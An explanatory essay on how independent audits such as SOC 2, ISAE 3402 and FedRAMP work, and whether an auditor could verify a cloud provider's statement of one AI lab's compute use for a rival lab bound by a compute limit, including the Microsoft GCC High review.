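# Independent audits of cloud providers' claims, from SOC 2 reports to AI compute statements

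## Why would rival AI labs want an independent check on a cloud provider's compute statement?

Businesses that rent computers from a cloud provider cannot inspect the provider's data centres themselves, so they rely on independent auditors, who examine how the provider runs its systems and write reports that customers may read. The best known are SOC 2 reports, which follow American accounting standards, and reports under the international standard ISAE 3402. The US government has its own programme, FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal use. Auditors might similarly check a compute statement, which is a provider's written claim about how much computing a named customer used in a given period. Unlike the usual audit report, this one would be written for the customer's competitors.

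Suppose that two AI labs, A and B, each promise to keep every training run below 10^26 FLOP. A training run is the long calculation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Compute is the computing work done by AI chips, called accelerators, which include Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, so the limit is a hundred trillion trillion operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of this size takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators for 90 days. Although the estimate is rough, it implies that a lab could not come close to doing such a run in its own offices.

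Lab B owns no data centres and rents accelerators from a hyperscaler, a cloud provider with very large data centres, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Every quarter the hyperscaler sends lab A a compute statement with B's total compute use. B is the subject lab, whose use the statement describes, and A is the relying lab, which has to decide whether to believe the statement before acting on it.

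How much A learns depends on the total. If B's total for all its work in the quarter is 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and B has no machines elsewhere, then no run within that quarter can have broken the limit. A run that straddles two quarters needs both statements. A learns much less from a total of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, because B may have trained several modest models and answered many customers' queries, or it may have done one forbidden run. In that case the hyperscaler would also have to state how B divided that compute.

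If lab A believes a false statement about lab B's compute, A holds back while B trains a bigger model. If A rejects a true one, their agreement to hold back collapses even though B kept its word, so an honest B also wants a checker whom A will believe. Holding back also hurts a lab's competitive position. OpenAI said its September 2026 pause in training and evaluation did so, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

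### The provider as a witness

The hyperscaler can plausibly attest to B's compute use because it runs the machines. It assigns them to B, records how long B holds them, and sends the bill. Heim and colleagues describe the records this produces. Providers bill for on-demand machines by periods from seconds to hours, and for reserved machines by days to months. They also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster and collect measurements to maintain the hardware. A provider can use the billing data alone to calculate an upper limit on a customer's compute use, without inspecting the customer's code or data.

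B's own word is weaker evidence. Heim and colleagues point out that AI companies have growing incentives to obscure what they report about themselves. In its 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. The board also gives reasons for watching compute in particular: developers cannot do without it, it takes up space in large facilities, and engineers can measure it. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

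In ordinary billing, B complains if the hyperscaler charges for machines that B never had, and the hyperscaler loses money if it leaves machines off the invoice. These opposing interests protect the accuracy of the invoice, but A does not receive it. If the hyperscaler told A that B used half of what it really used, B's bill and the hyperscaler's revenue would stay the same, and only A would be worse off. A also could not recalculate the figure itself, because, as Heim and colleagues note, no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use.

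The hyperscaler may also have a stake in the outcome. Google, for instance, sells cloud computing and builds frontier models. Such a provider could gain if a false statement led A to slow down, or if it overstated B's use and got B into trouble. Other providers profit from the subject lab's growth. Heim and colleagues single out close partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, as having "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". The sums have grown since. Anthropic disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion for data centres up to 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic розкрила зобов’язання на $895,4 млрд для дата-центрів*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Fortune.

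None of this shows that any hyperscaler would lie. A mistake in the records would mislead A as badly as a lie would, and A could not tell the two apart.

### The 2024 proposal and the rules behind it

The idea of the cloud provider as an intermediary comes from Heim and colleagues, who asked how a government, rather than a rival lab, could find out what AI developers were doing. They compared compute providers to banks, which keep records of their customers, verify their identities and report suspicious transactions. Compute providers, they argued, could do much the same for the few customers who use enough compute to build frontier models.

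They gave providers four roles, two of which bear on A's problem. As record keepers, providers would retain information about who used which machines and for how long, most of which they already collect. As verifiers, they would go further and compare a customer's claims with what the machines did. In one of their illustrations a developer has to report its compute use. The developer tells the provider what it used the machines for, perhaps several small models instead of one large one. The provider checks that account against actual use and flags any mismatch for investigation. (The remaining two roles are protecting the developer's models from theft and cutting off customers who break the rules.)

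In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged most of this technically feasible. They thought providers could probably tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model) and estimate how much compute each used. Providers could not confirm finer details, such as which data a developer trained on, without seeing the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues said they were offering a concept, not a finished policy.

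President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs to the government and owners of very large computing clusters to declare them. It also directed the Department of Commerce to make US cloud providers report any foreign customer who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A and B's limit is the same number. A real agreement would probably set a higher one today, since the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The order did not specify how anyone would verify the developers' reports, and Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers do it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Department of Commerce had finished its rules for cloud providers.

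Even with the order in force, the scheme would not have solved A's problem. A regulator that doubts a provider can demand documents, send inspectors and threaten to revoke its licence. Heim and colleagues wanted regulators to have such powers because they did not think providers should be taken at their word, and they suggested spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licensing. A rival lab has none of these powers, so it needs somebody else to check on its behalf, which an independent auditor might do.

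The example of a lab that rents all its computing is the favourable case, because some labs train in data centres they own and have no outside provider to act as a witness. Heim and colleagues wanted their scheme to cover internal use as well, so that a company could not escape it by declining to call itself a customer. For A, though, a statement by B about B's own machines would still be self-reporting.

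### The position in late 2026

Agreements like the one between A and B have become more politically feasible. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing frontier development. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not yet exist. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

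The government's main response brought in auditors, but for another purpose. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers: internal controls over a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Accord is voluntary, and the National Law Review notes that it sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors and no requirement to publish their findings.

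An auditor under the Accord examines a lab's controls over its own models and reports to that lab's own board. A could not learn from any of the four layers how much compute B had used. Later steps have not changed this. On 4 October the president announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December officials met the signatories, who agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

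The labs have begun to slow down individually. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training, the longest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. It also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable successors. According to Business Standard, OpenAI called the same day for common standards, so that cautious companies would not lose out to faster ones.

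A limit on compute may not be the right kind of promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named two ways the law might restrain the most powerful models: a cap on the compute companies use to raise capabilities, or a ban on training and releasing models above a given capability level without matching safeguards. He prefers the ban, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language account of the essays. The same article says A and B could face a legal problem, because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may be forming a cartel.

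Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a promise about capabilities would not make compute statements unnecessary, because a lab can evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on machines that nobody is watching. To trust a rival's promise about its models, a lab therefore has to know what all of the rival's machines are doing. The argument is good as far as it goes, but it requires much more disclosure than a quarterly total, and the more a scheme requires, the less willing the rival will be to take part.

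In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, propose that each AI company log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the resulting shares (Larsen and Dean, 2026). An independent auditor would then verify the disclosure. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail. In the full version, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that the basic method would fail against a company with strong reasons to cheat, but that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

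Under this plan the lab reports on itself. A hyperscaler's compute statement would come from outside the lab and could serve as a cross-check, because the accelerator-hours in B's own log, including idle time, should add up to the total B rented. As of 4 December 2026, however, there was no public sign of any cloud provider issuing a compute statement for a customer's rivals.

### What the relying lab needs

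A can act on the hyperscaler's statement only if the figure is accurate. If the hyperscaler reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that took 1.2 × 10^26, A does not know that B has broken its promise. This error can happen without bad faith, because billing records show how long B held the machines but not how much computation the chips did. The hyperscaler must therefore measure or assume the chips' utilisation, the share of their peak speed that B used.

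An accurate figure may still be incomplete. B might rent more machines through a subsidiary or from a second provider, and Heim and colleagues warn that a customer could train one model in stages across several providers or accounts. Each provider's statement would then be correct, but A would still have the wrong total. Completeness is harder to check than accuracy because an auditor can test the records the hyperscaler hands over but has to search for any it leaves out.

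The checker must also be independent of both the hyperscaler and B. The National Law Review points out, in discussing the Accord, that an evaluator a company hires and pays is in a different position from one a government agency appoints. An auditor the company chooses can still do meaningful work, but A would want to know what stops that auditor from pleasing the client.

A also has to be allowed to read the report. B has reasons to object, since a quarterly total could help A guess when B's next model will arrive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about a party's computing capacity can reveal strategic information. But if the auditor's report goes only to the hyperscaler and B, A has only their word that the auditor was satisfied.

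## How do SOC 2 and ISAE 3402 reports let customers rely on a provider they cannot inspect?

Ordinary cloud customers have a milder version of lab A's problem, since no provider could admit inspectors from thousands of customers. Accountants address this with an assurance engagement (called an attestation engagement in American standards), in which an independent practitioner tests a claim against stated criteria and reports a conclusion to third parties. The claim is the provider's statement that its controls work. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, such as requiring approval before an engineer can access customers' data.

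The provider hires and pays the auditor, so the customer still depends on somebody it did not choose. But the report gives the customer an outsider's account of how the provider runs its systems and where its procedures failed.

### Financial reporting and security

SOC 1 and ISAE 3402 reports are meant to support audits of customers' financial statements. Suppose a manufacturer hires a payroll company. The manufacturer's auditor has to check the wage bill, but the payroll company calculates it. The payroll company therefore hires its own auditor, the "service auditor", to report on the controls behind the calculation. The manufacturer's auditor, the "user auditor", then uses that report as evidence.

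The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued ISAE 3402 for reports on service providers' controls, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022) reproduces its text. The standard covers only controls likely to matter to customers' financial reporting, but these can include operational controls. For example, a payroll company that sends its clients' deductions to the tax authorities late can cost them interest and penalties, so its controls over prompt payment count. The American counterpart is SOC 1, which follows AT-C 320, a standard of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

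SOC 2 covers how a provider protects and runs its systems, whether or not this affects anyone's financial accounts. Auditors assess this against the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), whose title names its five categories. Security means protection against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage. Availability means customers can reach and use the system, although the category sets no minimum performance level. Processing integrity means processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Confidentiality covers any information the provider must restrict, such as trade secrets, while privacy covers only personal information.

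The criteria do not prescribe particular controls, but they come with "points of focus", suggestions that a provider may adapt or replace. The AICPA revised these suggestions in 2022 and left the criteria unchanged, according to *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023).

SOC 2 and ISAE 3402 reports both rest on more general standards. An auditor working under ISAE 3402 must also comply with ISAE 3000, which governs assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. The American rules have a similar structure, which the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) compares to building blocks. AT-C 105 applies to every attestation engagement, the 200 series adds rules for each level of service, and the 300 series adds rules for particular subjects. A SOC 1 auditor therefore applies AT-C 105, 205 and 320, and a SOC 2 auditor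 applies AT-C 105 and 205 with the trust services criteria.

The two systems are similar because the AICPA built AT-C 105 and 205 on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016). Auditors who follow the international standards use ISAE 3000 directly to report on a provider's security, because ISAE 3402 covers only controls relevant to customers' financial reporting.

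### What the provider claims

Under ISAE 3402, an auditor may agree to report on a cloud provider's controls only after deciding that the scope is not so narrow that the report would be useless to customers. The provider must agree to hand over all relevant records and give the auditor unrestricted access to its staff. It may not narrow the scope later to escape a bad result. The standard's example is a request to drop a control objective because the auditor would probably criticise it.

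Management then writes a description of the system, covering the services, how people and software process transactions, and the control objectives, which are what the controls are meant to achieve. If the risk is that someone records a transaction at the wrong amount or in the wrong period, the objective is to record both correctly. The description meets the common needs of many customers, so it may leave out details that matter to only one. It also need not be so detailed that a reader could use it to break into the system.

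Alongside the description, management makes a written statement, which American standards call an assertion. For a report on a whole year, management states that the description is fair, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they operated effectively throughout the year. Management needs its own grounds for these claims, usually from monitoring the controls as they run, and may not rely on the auditor's later work.

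Near the end of the audit, management also signs a letter confirming that it has given the auditor all relevant information and disclosed any fraud, design flaw or control failure it knows of. If management will not reaffirm its statement or confirm that it provided the information, the auditor must decline to give an opinion.

According to the AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a SOC 2 report has the same components as a SOC 1 report. The main difference is that SOC 1 controls serve the control objectives in the provider's description of its system, whereas SOC 2 controls serve the provider's commitments to its customers and the technical requirements that follow from them. Management makes those commitments in contracts, service level agreements and public statements. A hyperscaler has normally made no commitment to anyone to tell one lab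 the truth about another lab's compute, so an ordinary SOC 2 engagement would not test whether it does so.

### What the auditor tests

The auditor first checks whether the system in the description exists. ISAE 3402 requires the auditor to observe operations and inspect records as well as question staff. The auditor then assesses the design of the controls by identifying the risks, working out which controls are needed to address them, and considering whether those controls would be effective if people followed them.

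A Type 1 report covers the description and design of a provider's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, usually at least six months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively during it, with a list of the tests and their results. For example, a Type 1 report might show that a provider had a sensible access rule on 30 June, but customers would need a Type 2 report for evidence that staff followed it.

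For each Type 2 report, the auditor has to test every necessary control again. Good results from last year do not justify less testing this year, though bad ones may justify more. The amount of testing depends on the control. If managers carry out a review every quarter, the auditor can examine all four. Software that refuses every unapproved login applies the same rule each time, so one test may provide much of the evidence needed if the auditor also tests the controls over changes to that software. When people carry out a control hundreds of times a year and leave a record each time, the auditor tests a sample. If a control leaves no record, the auditor may have to test it at several points during the year.

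### Twenty-five access approvals

Suppose a hyperscaler requires a manager to approve an engineer's access to the systems that hold customers' usage records, and it grants such access 1,200 times in one year. The auditor picks 25 of these grants at random and checks whether each was approved, who approved it, whether that person had the authority, and whether the approval came before the access.

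ISAE 3402 requires that every item in the population have a chance of being selected for such a sample. An auditor who picks out 25 suspicious cases may learn a lot about them but cannot draw conclusions about the other 1,175. If the auditor cannot check a selected item, perhaps because the form is missing, and has no other suitable way to check it, the item counts as a deviation, the standard's word for a failure of the control.

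Suppose all 25 approvals are in order. If staff had skipped the approval in 5% of cases, or 60 times in the year, the chance of finding no failures in the sample would be about 0.95^25, or 28%. At a failure rate of 8.8%, the chance drops to 10%. The auditor can therefore say with 90% confidence that staff skipped the approval in fewer than about 9% of cases, which could still mean some 100 unapproved grants. The sample is decent evidence that people generally followed the rule but poor evidence that nobody broke it, and someone who wanted to alter lab B's records might need access only once.

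The test is also only as good as the list the auditor samples from. If the 25 items come from a file of approval forms, every one will have an approval, because engineers who got in without a form are not in the file. The auditor should start from the system's log of access actually granted, and should have some reason to think the log is complete.

Even a perfect result for all 1,200 grants would not show that the managers approved the right people, that those people behaved well once they had access, or that the usage records were correct. The result would also apply only to that year. Every Type 2 report must include a warning about projecting its results into the future.

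If one of the 25 approvals is missing, the auditor has to investigate why. The failure may fall within the rate the auditor expected and was prepared to accept. Otherwise the auditor can test more items, look for another control that achieves the same aim, such as a quarterly review that removes access nobody approved, or conclude that the control did not work. ISAE 3402 allows the auditor to dismiss the failure as a fluke only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work to establish that the rest of the population is unaffected.

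### The opinion and the exceptions

The auditor's opinion is a short text stating whether management's three claims hold "in all material respects". A Type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests and all the deviations found, usually called exceptions. The auditor must list the missing approval and the sample size, even after concluding that the hyperscaler achieved its objective. A failure that doesn't change the overall opinion may still matter a lot to a particular customer, and the auditor does not know each customer's circumstances. A careful reader therefore reads the exceptions as well as the opinion.

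When something is seriously wrong but limited in extent, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, accepting the provider's claims except for a stated matter. In one of the illustrations in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, a provider claims to protect its system with passwords, but the auditor finds them in two applications and not in two others. In another, a programming error has disabled an automatic check on loan payments for part of the year. The auditor can also give an adverse opinion, rejecting the claims, or a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion.

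In the illustration most relevant to compute, a computer error has deleted the records of a reconciliation. No control is known to have failed, but the auditor qualifies the opinion because they cannot test whether the reconciliation took place. An auditor of a hyperscaler's compute statement would face the same problem if the hyperscaler deleted its usage logs after a month.

An auditor may also come across fraud or uncorrected errors that could affect customers. If the provider has not told the customers and refuses to, ISAE 3402 requires the auditor to take "appropriate action". That may mean getting legal advice, modifying the opinion or withdrawing, but not necessarily telling the customers.

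### Reasonable assurance and weaker alternatives

ISAE 3402 permits only reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. American standards call the corresponding work an examination. An examination provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026).

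A review gives limited assurance. The practitioner mostly asks questions and looks for figures that seem out of line, then concludes whether anything found calls for a material change. Under the AICPA's 2026 draft, the practitioner does not have to obtain evidence that the information used is accurate and complete. A review would cost less than an examination and reveal less about B's activities, but it would give weak assurance on the two points A has most reason to worry about.

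In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the people who will use the report agree on a set of checks, and the practitioner performs them and reports the findings without giving an opinion or any other assurance. Under *AT Section 201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the regulator that oversees audits of US public companies, the report's users also take responsibility for whether the checks are sufficient.

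This might suit rivals who distrust each other's judgement but can agree on concrete steps. For instance, A, B and the hyperscaler could have an accountant compare twelve weeks of B's invoices with the logs that show which machines B held, and list every mismatch. A would know exactly what the accountant had done, but would have to decide for itself whether finding no mismatches meant that B had kept its promise.

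### Customers' own controls and subcontractors

Some of a provider's controls work only if its customers have controls of their own. A cloud provider can check passwords, but it does not know when an employee leaves a customer's company, so the customer has to close that person's account. ISAE 3402 calls these customer controls "complementary user entity controls". The provider lists them in its description, and the auditor states in its report that it has not evaluated them. This is reasonable when the reader is the customer, who can check its own accounts.

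Leaving controls to the customer works badly for a compute statement, because the customer is B. If the hyperscaler relied on B to declare which subsidiaries rented machines on B's behalf, the report A receives would depend partly on B's honesty for its conclusion.

Subcontractors create a similar gap. Many software companies run their products on a hyperscaler's machines, and their audit reports can treat the hyperscaler in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the software company's description covers the hyperscaler's relevant controls, and the software company's auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, the description names the hyperscaler's services but leaves out its controls, and the auditor does not test them. The auditor still tests how the software company monitors the hyperscaler, which may only involve checking that somebody reads the hyperscaler's own audit report. A customer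 that wants to know about the hyperscaler's controls has to obtain that report.

The inclusive method is generally feasible only if the provider and subcontractor are related or their contract provides for it. ISAE 3402 even lets a provider switch to the carve-out method partway through an engagement if it cannot arrange for the auditor to have access to the subcontractor. The report must state which method the provider used. But if the hyperscaler leased some of B's accelerators from another company and carved that company out, the auditor would not have tested the controls over those machines. A would know about the carve-out but still lack a reliable total.

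### Why one report can serve thousands of customers

An ISAE 3402 or SOC 2 report describes a system that all the customers share. The same access rules protect a hospital's records and a bank's, so an auditor can test them once for both customers. The auditor may look at individual customers' transactions or contracts while testing, but the report need not reveal them. It might state that 25 approvals were in order without identifying anyone whose data was involved. The hospital can therefore learn something about how its own records are protected without learning what is in the bank's.

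The auditor also does not need to know much about any one customer. ISAE 3402 acknowledges that neither the provider nor its auditor can tell whether a failed control would cause a material error in a particular customer's accounts. Each customer, or its own auditor, has to work that out.

Access to these reports is limited. A SOC 1 or ISAE 3402 report is for the provider, its customers and the customers' auditors. The AICPA lets a wider group use SOC 2 reports, including prospective customers, regulators and business partners exposed to risks from the system, provided they know enough about the system to understand the report. A provider that wants a public report can commission a SOC 3 report, which gives the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests and results.

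A compute statement, by contrast, is about a single customer. The hyperscaler could not give every customer the same report, and the format would no longer protect confidentiality by itself. ISAE 3402 explicitly excludes reports on a customer's "transactions or balances maintained by a service organization", and B's compute total for the quarter is very much like such a balance.

### Scope and quantity

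Providers have considerable freedom to decide what their auditors examine. Under ISAE 3402, the provider states the control objectives unless a law, regulator or other outside body sets them. In a SOC 2 engagement, the provider chooses which categories the report covers, according to *What's New With SOC 2*, a guide from the accounting firm KSM. The AICPA allows a report on a single category, so a hyperscaler with an impeccable security report may never have asked an auditor to check the accuracy of its metering. Processing integrity is the category closest to lab A's concern, but customers who care mainly about break-ins have little reason to insist on it.

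Auditors do not have to accept whatever scope they are given. Under ISAE 3402 they must consider whether the objectives are reasonable, and the standard suggests they also ask whether the objectives are complete. But they judge scope by the common needs of customers and, for ISAE 3402, of those customers' financial auditors. Lab A is neither a customer nor a customer's auditor, and it may need an objective that no customer has ever wanted. It would have to negotiate the scope before the engagement began, because reading the report closely could not make up for a badly chosen scope.

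Even if the scope included metering and the auditor found that the hyperscaler's controls over usage records had worked all year, the opinion would not certify that B used 7 × 10^25 FLOP, or any other amount. Good controls make a wrong figure less likely, but they can still miss a large error, and a figure produced under weak controls may happen to be right. Establishing the amount requires a substantive test, which checks the figure itself.

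Financial auditing already combines the two. The manufacturer's auditor uses the payroll company's SOC 1 report to judge how likely an error is and how much further checking to do, and does that checking with the manufacturer's own books. Lab A has neither B's books nor an auditor of its own to examine them.

### The general standards and their 2026 revision

An auditor could still examine a compute statement under the general standards, since neither ISAE 3000 nor AT-C 205 is limited to controls. In what O'Reilly's *Definitions of Terms* calls an assertion-based examination, one party measures something against criteria and the auditor obtains reasonable assurance about the measurement. A provider's count of FLOP could be examined this way if the parties first agreed on how to count.

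If A instead wanted an opinion on whether B had kept to its agreement with A, the American auditor would be reporting on compliance with a contract. The standard for that is AT-C 315, and the AICPA notes that practitioners generally do not use the trust services criteria for it. It would be simpler for A to ask for an opinion on the figure and do its own comparison with the limit.

Accountants already do similar work on other non-financial information. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information for 2023, 73% had a third party give assurance on at least part of it, according to Center for Audit Quality figures cited in the Journal of Accountancy. Demand for such assurance is one reason the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is revising its attestation standards. On 26 February 2026, the board published a draft that would rewrite AT-C 105, 205 and 210 and add two sections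 on sustainability reports. A second draft, published on 25 March, would adapt the remaining sections to fit.

The direct effect on SOC 1 is small because the board proposed only conforming changes to AT-C 320. The changes to AT-C 205 matter more for a possible compute statement. According to the Journal of Accountancy, auditors would have to assess risks at a finer level, which for many subjects means considering separately whether the reported items exist, whether anything is missing, and whether the amounts and classifications are right. The draft also strengthens the rules on suspected fraud and adds requirements for using another practitioner's report as evidence. Under those requirements, an auditor of a compute statement might use the hyperscaler's existing SOC 2 report.

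Comments on the draft attestation standards closed on 30 June 2026. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, responded that day in GAO's *June 30, 2026 letter commenting on American Institute of Certified Public Accountants* (2026). The Auditing Standards Board was expected to adopt the standards in 2027, after further deliberation, according to WICPA's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards* (2026). If the board adopts the drafts with their proposed date, the rules will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, although auditors may apply them earlier if they adopt the connected sections together.

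## What does FedRAMP do differently?

A provider largely decides what its SOC 2 auditor will examine, and a customer who finds the report too thin can do little except buy elsewhere. The US government buys enough cloud computing to set its own terms. It does this through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which sets the security requirements for cloud services, controls which firms may assess them, and can withdraw its approval.

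The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set up FedRAMP in a December 2011 memo. Before that, according to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, each agency vetted cloud services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. Congress gave the programme a legal basis with the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022. One section, reproduced on FedRAMP's website, requires OMB to make agencies obtain a FedRAMP authorisation when they use cloud services within the programme's scope. OMB's current instructions are in memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024), which replaced the 2011 memo.

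### Authorisation, reuse and monitoring

On the older route to approval, called Rev5, the provider works through a baseline of controls from SP 800-53 Revision 5, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) describes the steps. The provider assembles a package of evidence that can run to thousands of pages, hires an outside assessor, and finds a federal agency willing to sponsor it. If an official at that agency accepts the risk of using the service, FedRAMP does a final review before giving its own approval.

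SOC 2 has no equivalent of that official. A SOC 2 auditor gives an opinion and customers draw their own conclusions, but in a federal agency the official has to accept the risk in writing and may have to explain that decision if hackers get in.

Other agencies can reuse the package, but each one's own official must decide again. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people, inside and outside government, thought one authorisation meant the whole government had accepted the risk. Partly for that reason, FedRAMP now calls its own approval a "certification" and reserves "authorisation" for the agencies' decisions.

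Reuse saves a lot of work. For the year to September 2025, FedRAMP (2025) counted 131 Rev5 authorisations and 350 new cases of an agency reusing one. But reuse also makes later agencies depend on the first review. In the May preview of its new rules, FedRAMP (2026) let agencies ask questions but barred them from adding their own security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate found a demonstrable need.

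Providers must also keep reporting after they win approval, a process FedRAMP traditionally called continuous monitoring. Under the 2026 rules, they must submit quarterly reports, give notice of significant changes, and report some security incidents within as little as 15 minutes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). They must also respond to test messages, a requirement FedRAMP introduced after its messages about a government emergency directive failed to reach providers with badly maintained inboxes (FedRAMP, 2026). A provider that does not deal with FedRAMP's messages promptly can now lose its certification.

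These reports are useful only if an agency reads them. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the GAO told the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring.

### The assessors

FedRAMP's assessors have the same financial conflict of interest as SOC 2 auditors, because the provider hires and pays them. FedRAMP tries to counter this by restricting who can do the assessments. Under its current rules, it accepts assessments only from firms it recognises (FedRAMP, 2026). Each firm must hold accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), which examines it every year and reassesses it in full at least every two years.

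The assessing firm must staff its assessments with people who meet set qualifications, and work by anyone else does not count. It must report any foreign interest or influence every year, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours. If it has advised a provider on a service, it must wait two years before assessing that service, so that it does not check its own advice.

If A2LA finds faults, the firm has 75 days to correct them. After that, FedRAMP labels the firm "In Remediation" on its public marketplace, and the firm must submit a corrective action plan. FedRAMP can also demand a plan on its own initiative, for instance if a firm's testing was incomplete or the provider influenced the firm's findings. It can revoke a firm's recognition, and a second revocation is permanent. A firm that depends on FedRAMP work therefore has some reason to resist pressure from a client.

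The government also has its own reviewers. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, the 2022 Act makes FedRAMP responsible for assessing cloud services but lets it use independent assessors. An assessor's favourable report therefore doesn't necessarily settle FedRAMP's assessment, and it didn't for Microsoft's GCC High.

### Microsoft's GCC High

GCC High is a suite of Microsoft cloud services, including email, for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed its FedRAMP review from internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. An outside assessor evaluated the product first, followed by the Justice Department, which approved it in early 2020 and soon began using it. The package went to FedRAMP that April for a final review, which lasted more than four and a half years.

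FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it in transit. They agreed to start with a single service, the email platform Exchange Online. After some months, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where it encrypted and decrypted the data. By October 2023, the reviewers had spent 480 hours on the package and held 18 technical sessions, but they still did not have the diagrams. FedRAMP's interim director told Microsoft that it would have to start again if it wanted approval.

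A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors Microsoft had hired, admitted privately to FedRAMP in 2020 that they also could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to speak privately because it knew they might not want to criticise a client in an official report. It later put Kratos on a corrective action plan, and the former reviewer said FedRAMP believed Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder. Kratos stands by its assessment. It says Microsoft submitted every required diagram, and it denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. Coalfire declined to respond.

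The Justice Department, which already depended on GCC High, wanted FedRAMP to approve it. At a meeting in December 2023, the department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who attended. In 2024 a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a different team, which finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. The team found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

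FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. In its summary, the team noted that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product.

Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where it could, and has met FedRAMP's conditions. John Bergin, its representative in the talks, conceded that Microsoft's drawings had always been incomplete but blamed FedRAMP for never setting a standard for them. He also argued that FedRAMP should have accepted the conclusions of the assessors it had approved. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It did say that FedRAMP had strengthened its oversight since 2020, and that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet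 ethical and contractual expectations. It also said FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough.

Bergin's complaint about the missing standard is partly fair, because a provider and its reviewers can argue for years about evidence if nobody has specified what form it should take. But the reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail, which the missing standard does not explain. Much of the story comes from FedRAMP's side, some of it from anonymous sources, but the programme's own documents support the central point that FedRAMP approved a system its reviewers did not understand.

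This does not prove that GCC High was insecure, and ProPublica does not report that anyone broke into it. But FedRAMP had also authorised GCC, the cheaper version, and Chinese state-sponsored hackers stole senior officials' emails from it in 2023.

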